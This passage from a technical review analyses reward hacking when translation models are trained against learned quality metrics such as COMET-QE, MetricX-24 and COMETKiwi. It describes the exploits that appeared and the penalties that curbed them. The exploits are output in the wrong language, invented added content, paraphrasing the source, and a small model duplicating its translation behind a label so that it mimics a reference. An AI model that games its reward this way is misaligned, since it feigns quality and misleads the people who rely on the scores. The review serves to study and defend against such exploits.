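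*Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a translation model wrote Hindi digits inside code, equations and web addresses, where the instructions required ordinary ones. Removing one line from the prompt cut these errors from 1,012 to 607, but the mean MQM score rose only from 96.0 to 96.1. The digits had the right values in the wrong script, but here too the mean score barely reflected the errors.

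Checking directly for wrong numbers takes little effort. Amrhein and Sennrich did it with simple pattern matching, which produced some false alarms. But someone has to think of the check first.

### Do current metrics still miss them?

Recent evidence is more limited for xCOMET and MetricX than for older related metrics. The most direct test is in *Evaluating Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Translation Error Detection* (Kalogeros, Ntalakas and colleagues, 2026), which used COMETKiwi, a 2022 QE metric from the COMET family. Two translation experts put one error at a time into Greek translations of English sentences, and the researchers checked whether COMETKiwi scored the correct version higher.

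| Error | Correct version scored higher | Average difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| Name | 98.7% | 0.113 |
| Number | 89.3% | 0.015 |
| Date or time | 72.0% | 0.003 |

Names are no longer a weak point in this test, although its errors replaced whole names, which also lowered the older COMET's scores more than misspellings did. Numbers and dates are still a weak point. The 89 percent accuracy for them is limited reassurance because it comes from comparing two translations that differ in nothing else. The score difference of 0.015 is about an eighth of the difference for a name, and differences in wording within a group of samples could easily outweigh it.

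Kalogeros and colleagues ran the same test on five general-purpose models that turn sentences into vectors, scoring each translation by how similar its vector was to the source's. All five beat COMETKiwi on both numbers and dates. One of them, Jina Embeddings v3, builds on a version of XLM-RoBERTa and scored the translation with the correct number higher in 96.7 percent of cases. A network of this type can apparently be trained to tell numbers apart, which makes it more likely that the problem lies in the human ratings or in how metrics learn from them.

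In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) tested the largest versions of xCOMET and MetricX-24, but they put the wrong names into the reference and left the translation unchanged. When they swapped only a few names, the translation's score rose in 38 percent of cases with xCOMET and 30 percent with MetricX-24. They count each rise as a failure. But both metrics also receive the source, and a metric that relied on it would give almost the same score with either reference, so tiny random differences would raise the score about half the time. The data are also odd, because chrF rose by 43 points on average, and replacing a correct name in the reference should lower it. These results are therefore weak evidence of how either metric treats a wrong name in a translation.

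Quinjica, Bennett and colleagues (2026), in *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?*, altered translations, for example by turning a duke into a king. Every metric they tried, including xCOMET and MetricX-24, failed to detect some kinds of error, though MetricX-24 did best overall. These metrics were trained on modern languages very different from Classical Chinese, so they may do better on news text. But *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which compared automatic scores with human judgements, suggests a similar weakness. The scores matched human judgements on obvious hallucinations and reversed meanings, but not always on which words in a sentence matter most.

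## Rewards without a reference: invented text and wrong-language output

COMET can compare a translation with a reference. Its quality estimation (QE) versions can compare it only with the source, which makes them cheaper to use in training but easier to exploit. In *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) rewarded translation models with three QE metrics. (This is not the team that tested metrics on repeated text.) In the worst runs, the models began to write in the wrong language while the reward rose. Rejecting outputs of unusual length or in the wrong language prevented most of the damage.

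### What training without references saves and loses

Because a QE reward needs no human translations, it is most useful for languages with few translated texts. He et al. compared two ways of improving a model they had already fine-tuned on 200,000 sentence pairs. Adding up to 3 million pairs mined automatically from Wikipedia gave no consistent gain, while QE feedback on about 10,000 untranslated sentences gave a large one. The mined pairs were probably of poor quality, so this doesn't show that QE feedback beats good translations, but good translations are scarce for these languages.

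A QE metric doesn't use a reference, so it lacks one way to detect added content or a switch of language. Translations with these faults usually match the reference less well, and a reference-based metric can detect the mismatch. Using a reference doesn't guarantee this, since BLEURT uses one and still rewarded hotel reviews. He and colleagues didn't run a comparison with a reference-based reward, so their results don't show how much of the problem came from leaving the reference out.

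### Twelve training runs

He and colleagues used two models. LLaMA-2-7B is a general language model trained mainly on English, and NLLB-200-1.3B is a translation model that covers 200 languages. They first fine-tuned both on sentence pairs, in two settings:

- The high-resource setting had 2 million pairs and covered English–German and English–Chinese, in both directions.
- The low-resource setting had 200,000 pairs and covered English–Ukrainian and Ukrainian–Czech, in both directions.

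In each setting, one model learned all four directions at once. The three rewards were COMET-QE-DA, trained on DA scores; COMET-QE-MQM, which is COMET-QE-DA fine-tuned further on MQM scores; and UniTE-MUP in its source-only form. With two models and two settings, this made twelve combinations.

The training method was RAFT, which fine-tunes a model on its own best samples. Each round used 1,024 source sentences and kept the best of eight translations for each. Unlike policy-gradient training, RAFT does not directly lower the probability of the other seven. LLaMA went through 10 rounds and NLLB through 20.

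He and colleagues measured quality with BLEURT and the 2022 reference-based version of COMET. They relied mainly on BLEURT because COMET turned out to share some of the QE metrics' weaknesses.

### A correct translation with the lowest score

One of the Chinese sources is a heading about how to drink Red Label whisky. COMET-QE-DA scored three English-bound translations of it:

| Translation | Error | Score |
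|---|---|---|
| "The rule of drinking Red Label Whisky:" | none | 2.84 |
| The same heading, followed by five numbered rules such as never drinking alone | invented content | 5.60 |
| "So trinkt man Red-Label-Whisky:" | German instead of English | 4.58 |

If these were the best candidates in a group of eight, RAFT would train the model to append the drinking advice.

Both errors are understandable given the metric's inputs. The heading ends in a colon, so a list of rules is a plausible continuation, although the source contains none. The German version carries the meaning well and reads more naturally than the stiff English one. It would deserve a good score as a translation into German, and nothing in COMET-QE-DA's input indicates that the user wanted English.

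### How a rare error takes over

He et al. tracked the share of outputs with an abnormal length and the share in the wrong language. Both stayed low through the early and middle rounds, then rose sharply. A simple model of RAFT shows why the rise can come so late.

Suppose a fraction $p$ of the model's samples contain some error, and the metric always prefers a sample with that error. With $k$ candidates per source, the error wins whenever at least one candidate has it, so its share among the new training targets is

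$$p' = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

While $p$ is small, this is about $kp$. If the model then reproduces the error as often as it saw it in training, each round with $k = 8$ makes the error about eight times as common:

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samples with the error | 0.01% | 0.08% | 0.64% | 5.0% | 34% | 96% |

After two rounds, someone reading 100 outputs would probably see nothing wrong. Three rounds later, almost every output has the error. The error spreads more slowly in real training, because the metric doesn't always score outputs with the error higher and one round of fine-tuning shifts the model only part of the way. But the growth is still multiplicative, so a low error rate halfway through training is weak evidence of a low rate at the end.

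The formula also suggests that using more candidates is riskier, since a rare error has more chances to appear and be selected. He et al. found that the benefit of adding candidates levelled off, at least with their penalties in place, so a very large $k$ may add risk for little gain.

### COMET rose while BLEURT collapsed

The clearest failure occurred with NLLB in the low-resource setting, with COMET-QE-DA as the reward. The table gives scores before and after RAFT. The last column is chrF, which counts runs of characters shared with the reference.

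| Direction | COMET | BLEURT | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Ukrainian | 83.1 → 85.2 | 70.2 → 72.5 | 50.6 → 52.1 |
| Ukrainian to English | 71.1 → 64.7 | 62.7 → 33.2 | 45.3 → 10.2 |
| Ukrainian to Czech | 73.2 → 70.5 | 61.5 → 29.7 | 36.6 → 10.2 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 57.3 → 73.8 | 43.4 → 30.1 | 25.7 → 10.3 |
| Average | 71.2 → 73.6 | 59.4 → 41.4 | 39.5 → 20.7 |

On average, COMET rose by 2.4 points and BLEURT fell by 18.0. He and colleagues read the outputs and found severe off-target errors. The result was slightly worse with UniTE-MUP as the reward, as BLEURT fell to 39.4 and COMET rose by 2.3.

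COMET fell in two of the three directions that collapsed, but by only 6.4 and 2.7 points, while BLEURT fell by about 30. Most of the rise in the average COMET score comes from Czech to Ukrainian, where COMET rose by 16.5 points and BLEURT fell by 13.3. The model's earlier Ukrainian translations were so poor that COMET apparently scored fluent text in the wrong language higher.

A test in *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* makes this plausible. The test replaced a commercial system's English-to-Ukrainian translations with the same system's Russian translations, but kept the Ukrainian references. The 2022 version of COMET scored the Ukrainian at 0.832 and the Russian at 0.807. Chinese translations scored 0.540, still above the 0.472 for random, unrelated Ukrainian sentences. So even with a reference, COMET's score barely drops when the output switches to a closely related language. He and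 colleagues don't say which languages their NLLB model had switched to.

The same reward on the same languages raised LLaMA's BLEURT score from 58.6 to 69.6. He and colleagues plotted the training curves of four settings with COMET-QE-DA as the reward. One of them, probably this one judging by the final scores, showed no overoptimization. In two others, BLEURT rose at first and then declined, so stopping early would have kept most of the benefit. In the NLLB run, BLEURT fell from the start. He and colleagues suspect that the language pairs, the reward and the starting model all contribute to overoptimization. The contrast between LLaMA and NLLB supports the role of the starting model. It also resembles the BARTScore experiments of Yan and colleagues, where the same metric caused a collapse in some translation directions but not in one other.

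Selecting a checkpoint on development data did not fix the NLLB run. He et al. don't name the selection metric, but using BLEURT would presumably have led to a checkpoint from a very early round.

### Penalties for abnormal length and the wrong language

The repair, which He and colleagues call RAFT+, adds two checks to the reward. The deduction $\delta(x,y)$ equals a penalty $P$ if the length ratio $|y|/|x|$ falls outside an interval $[L,U]$, or if a language-identification program assigns the output $y$ to a language other than the requested one. If neither check flags the output, the deduction is 0. The new reward is

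$$r^{+}(x,y)=r(x,y)-\delta(x,y).$$

RAFT only compares candidates, so the penalty $P$ can be infinite, which excludes any flagged candidate. In the whisky example, the checks should remove the list for its length and the German version for its language. The correct translation then has the highest remaining score, 2.84.

The interval is strict. He and colleagues set $L$ and $U$ for each language pair to cover the most common 50 percent of length ratios in the fine-tuning data. If that means half of the sentence pairs, the check would reject the other half, even though they are human translations. Besides catching runaway lists, it therefore pushes every translation towards a typical length, whether or not the source calls for one.

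The next table gives average BLEURT scores. In the last three columns, the first number is for RAFT and the second for RAFT+.

| Model and setting | Before | COMET-QE-DA | COMET-QE-MQM | UniTE-MUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, high-resource | 67.6 | 69.7 / 70.3 | 70.5 / 70.9 | 69.4 / 70.1 |
| LLaMA, low-resource | 58.6 | 69.6 / 69.5 | 61.5 / 64.8 | 68.6 / 69.0 |
| NLLB, high-resource | 61.2 | 61.7 / 63.1 | 68.9 / 69.4 | 61.0 / 60.5 |
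| NLLB, low-resource | 59.4 | 41.4 / 65.9 | 51.9 / 65.6 | 39.4 / 65.8 |

The penalties turned all three collapses into gains of about six points. Elsewhere they mostly helped a little. They made the result slightly worse for NLLB in the high-resource setting with UniTE-MUP, where the model ended below its starting score with or without them. He and colleagues suspect that this run had errors that neither check detects.

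It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the QE metric. A useful control would have picked at random among the candidates that pass both the length and language checks. If a model often writes in the wrong language, this filtering alone should raise its scores. He et al. report no such run, nor one with only one of the checks.

They did ask professional translators to compare the starting LLaMA model with the RAFT+ version on English–Chinese test sentences. The translators rated RAFT+ better or equal in 92.5 percent of cases from English to Chinese and 87.3 percent from Chinese to English, but most of these were ties. On a poster about the work, He and colleagues reported 24.1 percent wins and 68.4 percent ties from English to Chinese, and 31.4 percent wins and 55.9 percent ties from Chinese to English. RAFT+ still won about three times as often as it lost from English to Chinese,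 and about two and a half times as often from Chinese to English.

This is good evidence that QE feedback with penalties can improve translations for human readers. It is weak evidence for the effect of the penalties themselves, because the translators never compared RAFT+ with RAFT, and they didn't judge output from NLLB or in the low-resource languages, where the collapses happened.

### Hallucinations of normal length

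The checks cover only the length and language of an output, so a fluent hallucination in the right language can pass both. Guerreiro et al. collected one about a hotel near the station in Stockholm that has 14 words, while its source, the complaint about ticket prices, has 13. He et al. count repetition as a length error, but repetition doesn't always make the output longer. Given a 13-word German sentence defining the term "aporia", Guerreiro et al.'s model wrote 12 English words, stating twice that aporia is the name of aporia.

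Of the 294 hallucinations that the translators confirmed, 208 were largely fluent text with little or no connection to the source, and 86 were repetitive. A QE metric would need to catch the fluent ones by itself. Guerreiro and colleagues tested a 2020 version of COMET-QE, which found ordinary translation errors about as well as reference-based COMET did but flagged less than half as many hallucinations.

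Newer metrics are better at detecting hallucinations. *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation* (2022) reports that COMETKiwi clearly outperformed the older COMET-QE on the same data, and suggests that this is because COMETKiwi's training data included many hallucinations. *xCOMET* (2023) reports that xCOMET mostly ranks hallucinations below other errors. But both tests used hallucinations from a model that had not been trained to maximize a metric. A policy trained that way would drift towards whichever hallucinations the metric still misses.

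The best reference-free detector in the study by Guerreiro and colleagues was the translation model's confidence, measured as the average log-probability of the output's tokens. This confidence tends to be low for hallucinations. As a third check in RAFT+, it would probably fail if it came from the model being trained, because training on a hallucination makes the model more confident in it. Using a frozen copy of the starting model to measure confidence would avoid that problem, but it might also reject good translations to which the starting model assigned a low probability.

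### Weak language identification

The language check is only as reliable as the program that identifies the language. He and colleagues acknowledge that such programs are unreliable for languages with very little data. *DIVERS-Bench* (2025) reports F1 scores above 85 for well-resourced languages and often below 30 for poorly resourced ones. In *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) tested eight programs on web text in 109 languages, labelled by native speakers. None did well across all types of text, and earlier tests had overestimated accuracy on web pages for many languages. Translations of edited text are cleaner than web pages, so the check may work better in training than these figures suggest.

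*OpenLID-v3* (2026) warns that a language-identification program can do well on a large multilingual test and still need separate testing on closely related languages. COMET also barely distinguishes these languages, so the check is weakest where COMET is most likely to miss output in the wrong language.

Even a moderately good language check misses some wrong-language samples. Suppose 5 percent of samples are in a related language and the program mistakes half of those for the requested one. Then 2.5 percent of all samples are wrong and unflagged, and a group of eight contains at least one of them with probability $1-0.975^8$, or about 18 percent. If the metric scores those samples higher than the others, they can become more common from round to round, as before.

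False alarms also do harm. If the program rejects most correct sentences in some dialect, the model learns to avoid that dialect or to write in whatever style the program recognizes.

### Penalties in policy-gradient training

An infinite penalty works only with selection. GRPO averages the rewards in a group, so one infinite value would make every advantage meaningless. Later projects use finite values, such as the −25 that Liu and colleagues give for the wrong language. *PEGRL* (2026) gives repetitive or endless outputs a total reward of −1. *SSR-Zero* (2025) has the model grade its own translations and instructs it to give a zero for irrelevant content or the wrong language.

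The size of a finite penalty affects how much the policy learns about the other outputs. If four outputs have rewards of −2, −3, −4 and −25, the last for being in the wrong language, the mean is −8.5 and the standard deviation is about 9.55, so the advantages are 0.68, 0.58, 0.47 and −1.73. The update strongly discourages the wrong language, which RAFT+ cannot do directly. But it reinforces the three acceptable translations almost equally, so the policy learns little about which is best.

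He et al. tried one method that uses all the candidates, minimum risk training. It overoptimized without penalties and still did not converge stably with a penalty of 1. They report this only in a short appendix, so it is weak evidence about policy-gradient methods in general.

*Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* (Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa, 2026) applied GRPO to NLLB itself, training the 600-million and 1.3-billion-parameter versions to translate from English into 13 languages. The reward averaged the COMETKiwi score and the similarity between LaBSE's vectors for the source and the output. Training used about 1,000 English sentences, a single graphics card and no language check. chrF++ scores rose for every language, with the largest gain, 5.03 points, for Traditional Chinese. In a blind comparison of 50 sentence pairs in that language, annotators preferred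 the trained 600-million-parameter model 68 percent of the time and the original 8 percent. They had no clear preference for Turkish, Bengali and Polish, where the gains were smaller.

Garcia-Estrada and colleagues added LaBSE to guard against fluent but unfaithful translations. It does not penalize copying, because a copy of the source has the same vector as the source and gets the maximum similarity of 1. Their models evidently did not learn to copy in the short runs. Each run trained a small add-on to the network for a single language pair, which may have made switching languages harder than in the four-direction models of He and colleagues. The source language is a less likely explanation. Their main runs translated from English, as did the one direction that survived the NLLB collapse, but further runs from Spanish into seven languages showed a similar pattern of gains.

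A longer run of 10,000 steps did collapse for Tibetan, with chrF++ below 2. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues blame the standardization in GRPO. Late in training, all the samples for a source had nearly the same reward, and dividing by a tiny standard deviation turned small differences into large updates. They add 0.0001 to the standard deviation to prevent this, but that is too little. If half the samples score 0.800 and half 0.801, the standard deviation is 0.0005 and the advantages are still ±0.83.

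This explains how noise could come to drive the training. But an exploit would look similar, since a policy that had settled on one kind of bad output would also produce samples with nearly equal rewards. Checking the reward could distinguish the two explanations, because noise should have lowered it along with chrF++, while an exploit would have kept it high.

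## MetricX as a reward for a multilingual language model

According to Liu and colleagues, MetricX-24 agreed with human ratings better than any other QE metric in the 2024 WMT competition. Its training data also includes synthetic examples of several crude errors. Even so, training the model with MetricX-24 as the only reward raised the share of outputs in the wrong language from 7.67 to 92.43 percent. Adding two more reward terms brought that share down to 4.44 percent, and human raters preferred the resulting model to the original.

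### Training on text without translations

Liu and colleagues wanted to improve translation into languages with few translated texts, so they trained on news sentences in 22 languages without any translations. They used 250 sentences for each of 1,016 translation directions. They kept only directions where the starting model scored between 1 and 20 on spBLEU, which excluded the easiest and hardest ones. This selection requires reference translations, but skipping it made the final model only slightly worse.

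GRPO sampled eight translations per sentence, and the hybrid version of MetricX-24 scored each one against the source sentence, without a reference translation. Every run used the same weak KL penalty, which didn't prevent the exploits. A stronger penalty might have, but no run tested one.

### A translation that supplies its own reference

Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a language model with half a billion parameters, learned an odd exploit in a preliminary run with MetricX as the only reward. It gave its translation twice in every output. In the example that Liu and colleagues print, a line reading "Chinese translation:" separates the two copies.

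They attribute this to the metric's hybrid design. MetricX-24 reads its labelled inputs as one string, and only the text in that string indicates whether a reference is present. Without a reference, the string ends with the policy's output. The policy adds a label and a second copy of its output, which makes the input look as if it includes a reference that matches the candidate perfectly.

Juraska and colleagues found that MetricX did not reliably give good scores to translations identical to the reference, so they taught it to reward them by adding synthetic examples to its training data, each labelled with a perfect score of 0.

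A test by Juraska and colleagues seems to contradict this explanation. They pasted translations twice with only a space in between, and MetricX-24, working without references, scored the single copy better 98.14 percent of the time. Because it did so well, they left such duplicates out of the training data. Plain repetition therefore rarely improves the score. The exploit may depend on the label between the copies, since it resembles the metric's own "reference:" label. Scoring the same outputs with and without the label would settle this. Another useful test would be to repeat the training run with the version of MetricX-24 trained only on examples without references. If the hybrid design causes the exploit, the exploit should disappear.

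The example scores −2.91, about the penalty for three minor errors, but the translation should score much lower. The source is the sentence about making gymnastics safe, and the Chinese text translates USA Gymnastics as a general sports association and never mentions gymnastics. Liu and colleagues don't give the score for a single copy, so it is unclear how much the repetition added to the score.

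Larger models such as Qwen3-8B and LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca never did this. Small models probably repeat themselves more often when sampling, which gives training some repetition to reinforce. The larger models may instead have found an easier exploit first.

### Other languages, paraphrases and added content

The other exploits work without manipulating the input format. The table gives MetricX scores, all computed without a reference, for outputs shown in Liu and colleagues' paper. A paraphrase here is an output that restates the source in the source language instead of translating it.

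| Source sentence and requested direction | Wrong language | Paraphrase | Added content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety in gymnastics, English to Chinese | −2.36 (Korean) | −3.08 | −2.05 |
| A doorbell company, English to Chinese | −3.59 (Japanese) | −0.66 | −3.70 |
| Workers and superiors, French to German | −0.35 (Italian) | −0.37 | −0.29 |
| Drug-resistant tuberculosis, English to Spanish | −1.85 (Portuguese) | – | −3.11 |
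| Dinosaur feathers, English to Polish | −3.52 (Slovak) | – | −3.17 |

Every score is better than −5, the penalty for a single major error. Some of the added content is false. For example, the Chinese output about the doorbell company says that its main business was attracting customers with doorbells, but the source says only that the founder couldn't hear his doorbell from his garage.

These examples don't include scores for correct translations, so they can't show that MetricX prefers the bad outputs. The training run is better evidence, because under GRPO, wrong-language outputs could hardly have spread to 92 percent of the total unless they usually scored above their group's average. They probably did so because the model writes some languages much better than others. If a user asks for Xhosa and the model answers in good English, the English may well be a more accurate translation of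 the source than its Xhosa would have been.

The synthetic training data doesn't cover this case. Juraska and colleagues included random words and fluent but unrelated sentences, but took both from texts in the requested language. Their list has no category for paraphrases of the source or for plausible added clauses either. It does include truncated translations, and MetricX-24 scored the full version better in 97.25 percent of cases without a reference. This may be why Liu and colleagues name omission as an exploit but print no example of it. They rely on average length instead:

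| | Original model | MetricX only | MetricX and language check | Full reward | References |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong language | 7.67% | 92.43% | 3.96% | 4.44% | 0% |
| Average length in tokens | 83.02 | 40.00 | 79.09 | 65.24 | 62.04 |

Output length is weak evidence of padding here. The 40 tokens under MetricX alone may reflect the change of language, because tokenizers split poorly resourced languages into many more pieces than English. The original model wrote the longest outputs, and training on MetricX with the language check made them slightly shorter on average, which looks more like a failure to remove padding than like learning to pad. But a few very long outputs can distort an average. If 2 percent of the original outputs ran to 1,000 tokens, they alone would add almost 20 tokens to the mean. Training could have removed those and still lengthened ordinary translations.

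### The repaired reward

Liu and colleagues call their method WALAR. With $x$ for the source and $y$ for the output, its reward is

$$r(x,y)=\begin{cases}-25 & \text{if the language is wrong}\\ \mathrm{MetricX}(x,y)+20\,F(x,y') & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The language check first uses MaskLID to find and mask passages in a different language from the rest of the output, which leaves $y'$. GlotLID, which covers more than 1,600 languages, then identifies the language of $y'$. GlotLID alone often missed outputs that mixed languages. Without this check, the word-alignment term would encourage such mixing, because an untranslated source word matches itself perfectly.

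The term $F$ measures how well the words of the source and the output correspond. BGE-M3, a multilingual embedding model, turns each token into a vector. A source token and an output token form a pair if their similarity exceeds a small threshold in both directions. With $a$ pairs, $m$ source tokens and $n$ output tokens, precision is $a/n$ and recall is $a/m$, so their F1 score simplifies to

$$F=\frac{2a}{m+n}.$$

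Suppose, with invented MetricX scores, that a source has ten tokens. A good translation also has ten, nine of which pair with source tokens, and it scores −2.5. A padded version adds six tokens that match nothing in the source, and it scores slightly higher, at −2.0.

| | Pairs | Output tokens | $F$ | MetricX | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good translation | 9 | 10 | 18/20 = 0.90 | −2.5 | 15.5 |
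| Padded translation | 9 | 16 | 18/26 ≈ 0.69 | −2.0 | 11.8 |

The padded version would be 0.5 ahead on MetricX alone, but it is about 3.7 behind under the full reward. Omission also lowers the reward sharply. A translation that keeps only six of the ten tokens, all paired, has an $F$ of 12/16 = 0.75, so its reward would be only 15.0 even with a perfect MetricX score.

The language check blocks paraphrases of the source and answers in other languages, and the alignment term discourages adding or omitting content. That leaves MetricX to score qualities such as grammar and word choice.

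Neither addition clearly blocks self-made references. Suppose the policy repeats the good translation from the example, giving an output of 20 tokens. If each source token pairs with only one of the copies, $F$ falls to 18/30 = 0.60 and the reward drops by 6 points. If each pairs with both, there are 18 pairs, $F$ rises to 36/30 = 1.20, and the reward increases by 6 points. $F$ can exceed 1 because the formula counts pairs rather than distinct tokens, and the threshold of 0.001 is low enough to allow several pairs per token. The result depends on how the embedding model treats the copies. The reported WALAR runs can't show which case occurs, because they all used larger models, which did not produce the exploit.

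### What each term contributed

The ablation study trained LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca with parts of the reward. "From" and "into" refer to translation from and into seven languages, including English, Arabic and Swahili. Outputs in the wrong language count as 0 in the xCOMET scores.

| Reward | spBLEU, from | xCOMET, from | spBLEU, into | xCOMET, into |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 15.73 | 65.73 | 18.81 | 69.46 |
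| MetricX | 1.47 | 0.01 | 3.27 | 0.13 |
| MetricX and language check | 12.38 | 70.84 | 13.71 | 72.95 |
| Full reward | 18.11 | 70.25 | 20.87 | 72.43 |

The xCOMET scores in the second row look too low. If 7.57 percent of outputs were still in the right language, they should have contributed several points. The scores may be on a scale from 0 to 1, in which case they would correspond to 1 and 13, which would fit the other result well and still mean that the model had collapsed.

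The language check restored xCOMET and most of spBLEU. Adding the alignment term then raised spBLEU by 6 to 7 points but lowered xCOMET by about half a point. No run in the table uses both the language check and the alignment term without MetricX, so much of the improvement may have come from them rather than from MetricX. This is a serious possibility because $F$ has a weight of 20, so a difference of only 0.05 in $F$ counts as much as a whole MetricX point.

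Liu and colleagues also varied that weight and tested each model on validation data:

| Weight of $F$ | spBLEU | MetricX | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.88 | −4.38 | 73.58 |
| 5 | 18.32 | −4.82 | 73.99 |
| 10 | 19.21 | −5.17 | 73.44 |
| 15 | 19.55 | −5.15 | 72.85 |
| 20 | 19.71 | −5.27 | 72.53 |
| 25 | 16.66 | −5.35 | 71.09 |

A weight of 5 gives about 80 percent of the spBLEU gain and the best xCOMET score. This fits the example above, where any weight over about 2.4 makes the good translation score higher. They still chose 20 because it had the highest spBLEU and they distrusted learned metrics after training on one.

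That distrust is reasonable, but the drop in xCOMET as the weight rose from 5 to 20 has two possible explanations. The alignment term may have stopped the policy from exploiting flaws that xCOMET shares with MetricX, in which case the lower score is more accurate. Alternatively, the term may have made translations too literal. An idiom translated freely produces fewer aligned pairs than the same idiom translated word for word, so the term discourages free translations. At a weight of 25, all three scores fell, which suggests that the alignment term can itself be overoptimized, although a single bad run could produce the same result.

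### How independent the checks were

Several of the measures that improved are closely related to the reward. After training with the full reward, which included MetricX, LLaMAX's average MetricX score rose from −7.42 to −5.40, though the evaluation gave MetricX reference translations that it lacked during training. GlotLID determined both which outputs were penalized in training and which counted as wrong-language in the results. If the policy had learned to write text that GlotLID misidentifies, the reported error rate would not reveal it.

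Gemini 3 Flash is more independent because its scores were not used in training. It scored each translation from 0 to 100 given the source and the reference, where 66 means a good translation with minor issues. The average rose from 57.25 to 67.03. GlotLID also affected this result, because Liu and colleagues gave the lowest score to any output it identified as being in the wrong language. If 7.67 percent of the original outputs and 4.44 percent of the new ones received a zero this way, the average for the remaining outputs rose from about 62 to about 70. Most of the gain therefore came from translations that passed the language check both before and after training.

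Human raters, the most independent check, also favoured the trained model. The raters were native speakers who saw the two models' translations in random order. For translation from Azerbaijani to Portuguese, they preferred the trained model in 42 percent of cases and the original in 24 percent. For English to Kannada, the figures were 51 and 10 percent.

The human raters and Gemini compared the final model only with the original, not with the model trained without the alignment term. The only evidence that this term improved translations therefore comes from spBLEU and output length. Human raters could have tested this directly by marking added and missing content in the outputs of the models trained with and without the term.

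The gains were smaller for the other two models Liu and colleagues trained. xCOMET rose by 3.8 points for Qwen3-8B and 3.0 for Translategemma-4B-it, compared with 6.4 for LLaMAX, and spBLEU rose by at most one point. NLLB-200-1.3B, a dedicated translation model about a sixth of LLaMAX's size, still beat the trained LLaMAX on spBLEU, by 24.32 to 19.49, and matched it on xCOMET.

### Guards in other systems

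*TAT-R1* (2025) had already used word alignment as a reward, combining three alignment-based rewards with COMET and a format reward under GRPO. It aimed to translate technical terms correctly rather than to prevent exploits. Terminology improved considerably, while general translation quality stayed about the same. This suggests that alignment rewards are also useful for content words that barely affect a sentence-level score.

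Explicit language checks have worked well elsewhere. Ichihara and colleagues trained a Llama model to translate from English into Chinese, and with ordinary GRPO 68.7 percent of its outputs were not in Chinese. A large penalty for such outputs cut this to 1.2 percent. Their own method, which balances the influence of the rewards so that none dominates, was less effective than the penalty when used alone, at 5.6 percent, but combining the two reached 0.6 percent.

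*PEGRL* relies more on references. Its model drafts a translation and then edits it, and the reward for an edited version adds COMETKiwi to chrF++ or BLEU. The draft receives the average reward of its edited versions. A translation in the wrong language might keep its COMETKiwi score but would lose most of its overlap with the reference, so the method has some protection against this exploit without a language check. It needs parallel text, though only 6,000 to 7,000 sentence pairs for Finnish and Turkish.

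The −1 penalty for overlong output guards only against extreme cases, because the limit is 512 tokens and a translated sentence with an invented clause is far shorter than that.

A second rule is meant to stop the model from leaving poor drafts unedited. The reward is zero if the model returns the draft unchanged and its estimated quality is below 0.95. This threshold seems much too high. In one Finnish example, the draft correctly conveys someone's concern about the loss of food, but COMETKiwi scores it 0.88, so leaving it unchanged would earn nothing. An edit that replaces "loss" with a misspelled word for "use" earns 0.88, the sum of 0.48 from COMETKiwi and 0.40 from chrF++. The rule therefore rewards the model for damaging a good draft, at least if COMETKiwi provides the quality estimate.

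Two language models compared translations from *PEGRL* with those from a baseline trained on the same metrics without the editing stage. From English to Finnish, Gemini 3 Pro preferred PEGRL in 540 of 998 cases and the baseline in 310, but from Chinese to English it preferred PEGRL in 459 and the baseline in 453. Because both systems trained on the same metrics, they may exploit them in the same ways, which a comparison between the two could easily miss. The paper acknowledges that these preferences don't fully rule out effects specific to the metrics.

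Guards are also necessary when the goal is a low QE score. *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO* (2026) trains a model to rewrite sentences to be harder to translate, and rewards it when the estimated translation quality falls. The easiest way to achieve this would be to write nonsense, so the reward subtracts 2 if the length ratio is below 0.5 or above 2.0, and a separate check counts grammatical errors. The reward also adds 0.5 if the rewrite's similarity to the original is at least 0.70 and subtracts 0.5 otherwise. A rewrite with a similarity of 0.71 gets the same 0.5 as one with 0.99, so the reward does not encourage the policy to stay closer to the original than the threshold requires. The alignment score in WALAR avoids this problem because every missing or added word changes it, but this also gives the policy a continuous score to exploit.

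## Why a metric that agrees with human raters can still mislead training

MetricX-24 agreed with human raters better than any other quality estimation (QE) metric of its year, yet a model trained on it alone wrote mostly in the wrong language. Both results can hold because agreement is averaged over translations from ordinary systems, while training moves the model towards whatever the metric scores highest.

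### What agreement with raters guarantees

Suppose one output in 1,000 is an exploit, and the metric gets every comparison involving it wrong. Only about 0.2 percent of random pairs contain one. If the metric orders 80 percent of the other pairs correctly, its overall accuracy is still 79.8 percent, and nobody comparing metrics would notice the difference. Rated translations also tend to be the systems' best outputs rather than random samples, so the exploit may not appear among them.

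Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, make this gap part of their definition of reward hacking. A proxy reward has to correlate with true quality on the outputs of some base policy. Hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy ends up with lower true quality than the base policy. They also prove how much a correlation of $r$ guarantees. Let $\Delta U$ be the gain in the proxy and $\Delta V$ the gain in true quality, both measured in standard deviations under the base policy. Then

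$$\Delta V \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta U - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right),$$

where $\chi^2$, the chi-squared divergence, measures how far the new policy is from the base policy.

If a policy now produces only the 1 percent of outputs that the metric scored highest, in their original proportions, $\chi^2$ is 1/0.01 − 1 = 99. With a correlation of 0.9, the square root is about 4.3. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the top 1 percent average only 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, so the bound guarantees no improvement. Quality would still rise in most cases, because the bound covers the worst case. But exploits are close to the worst case, since they combine a top score with low quality.

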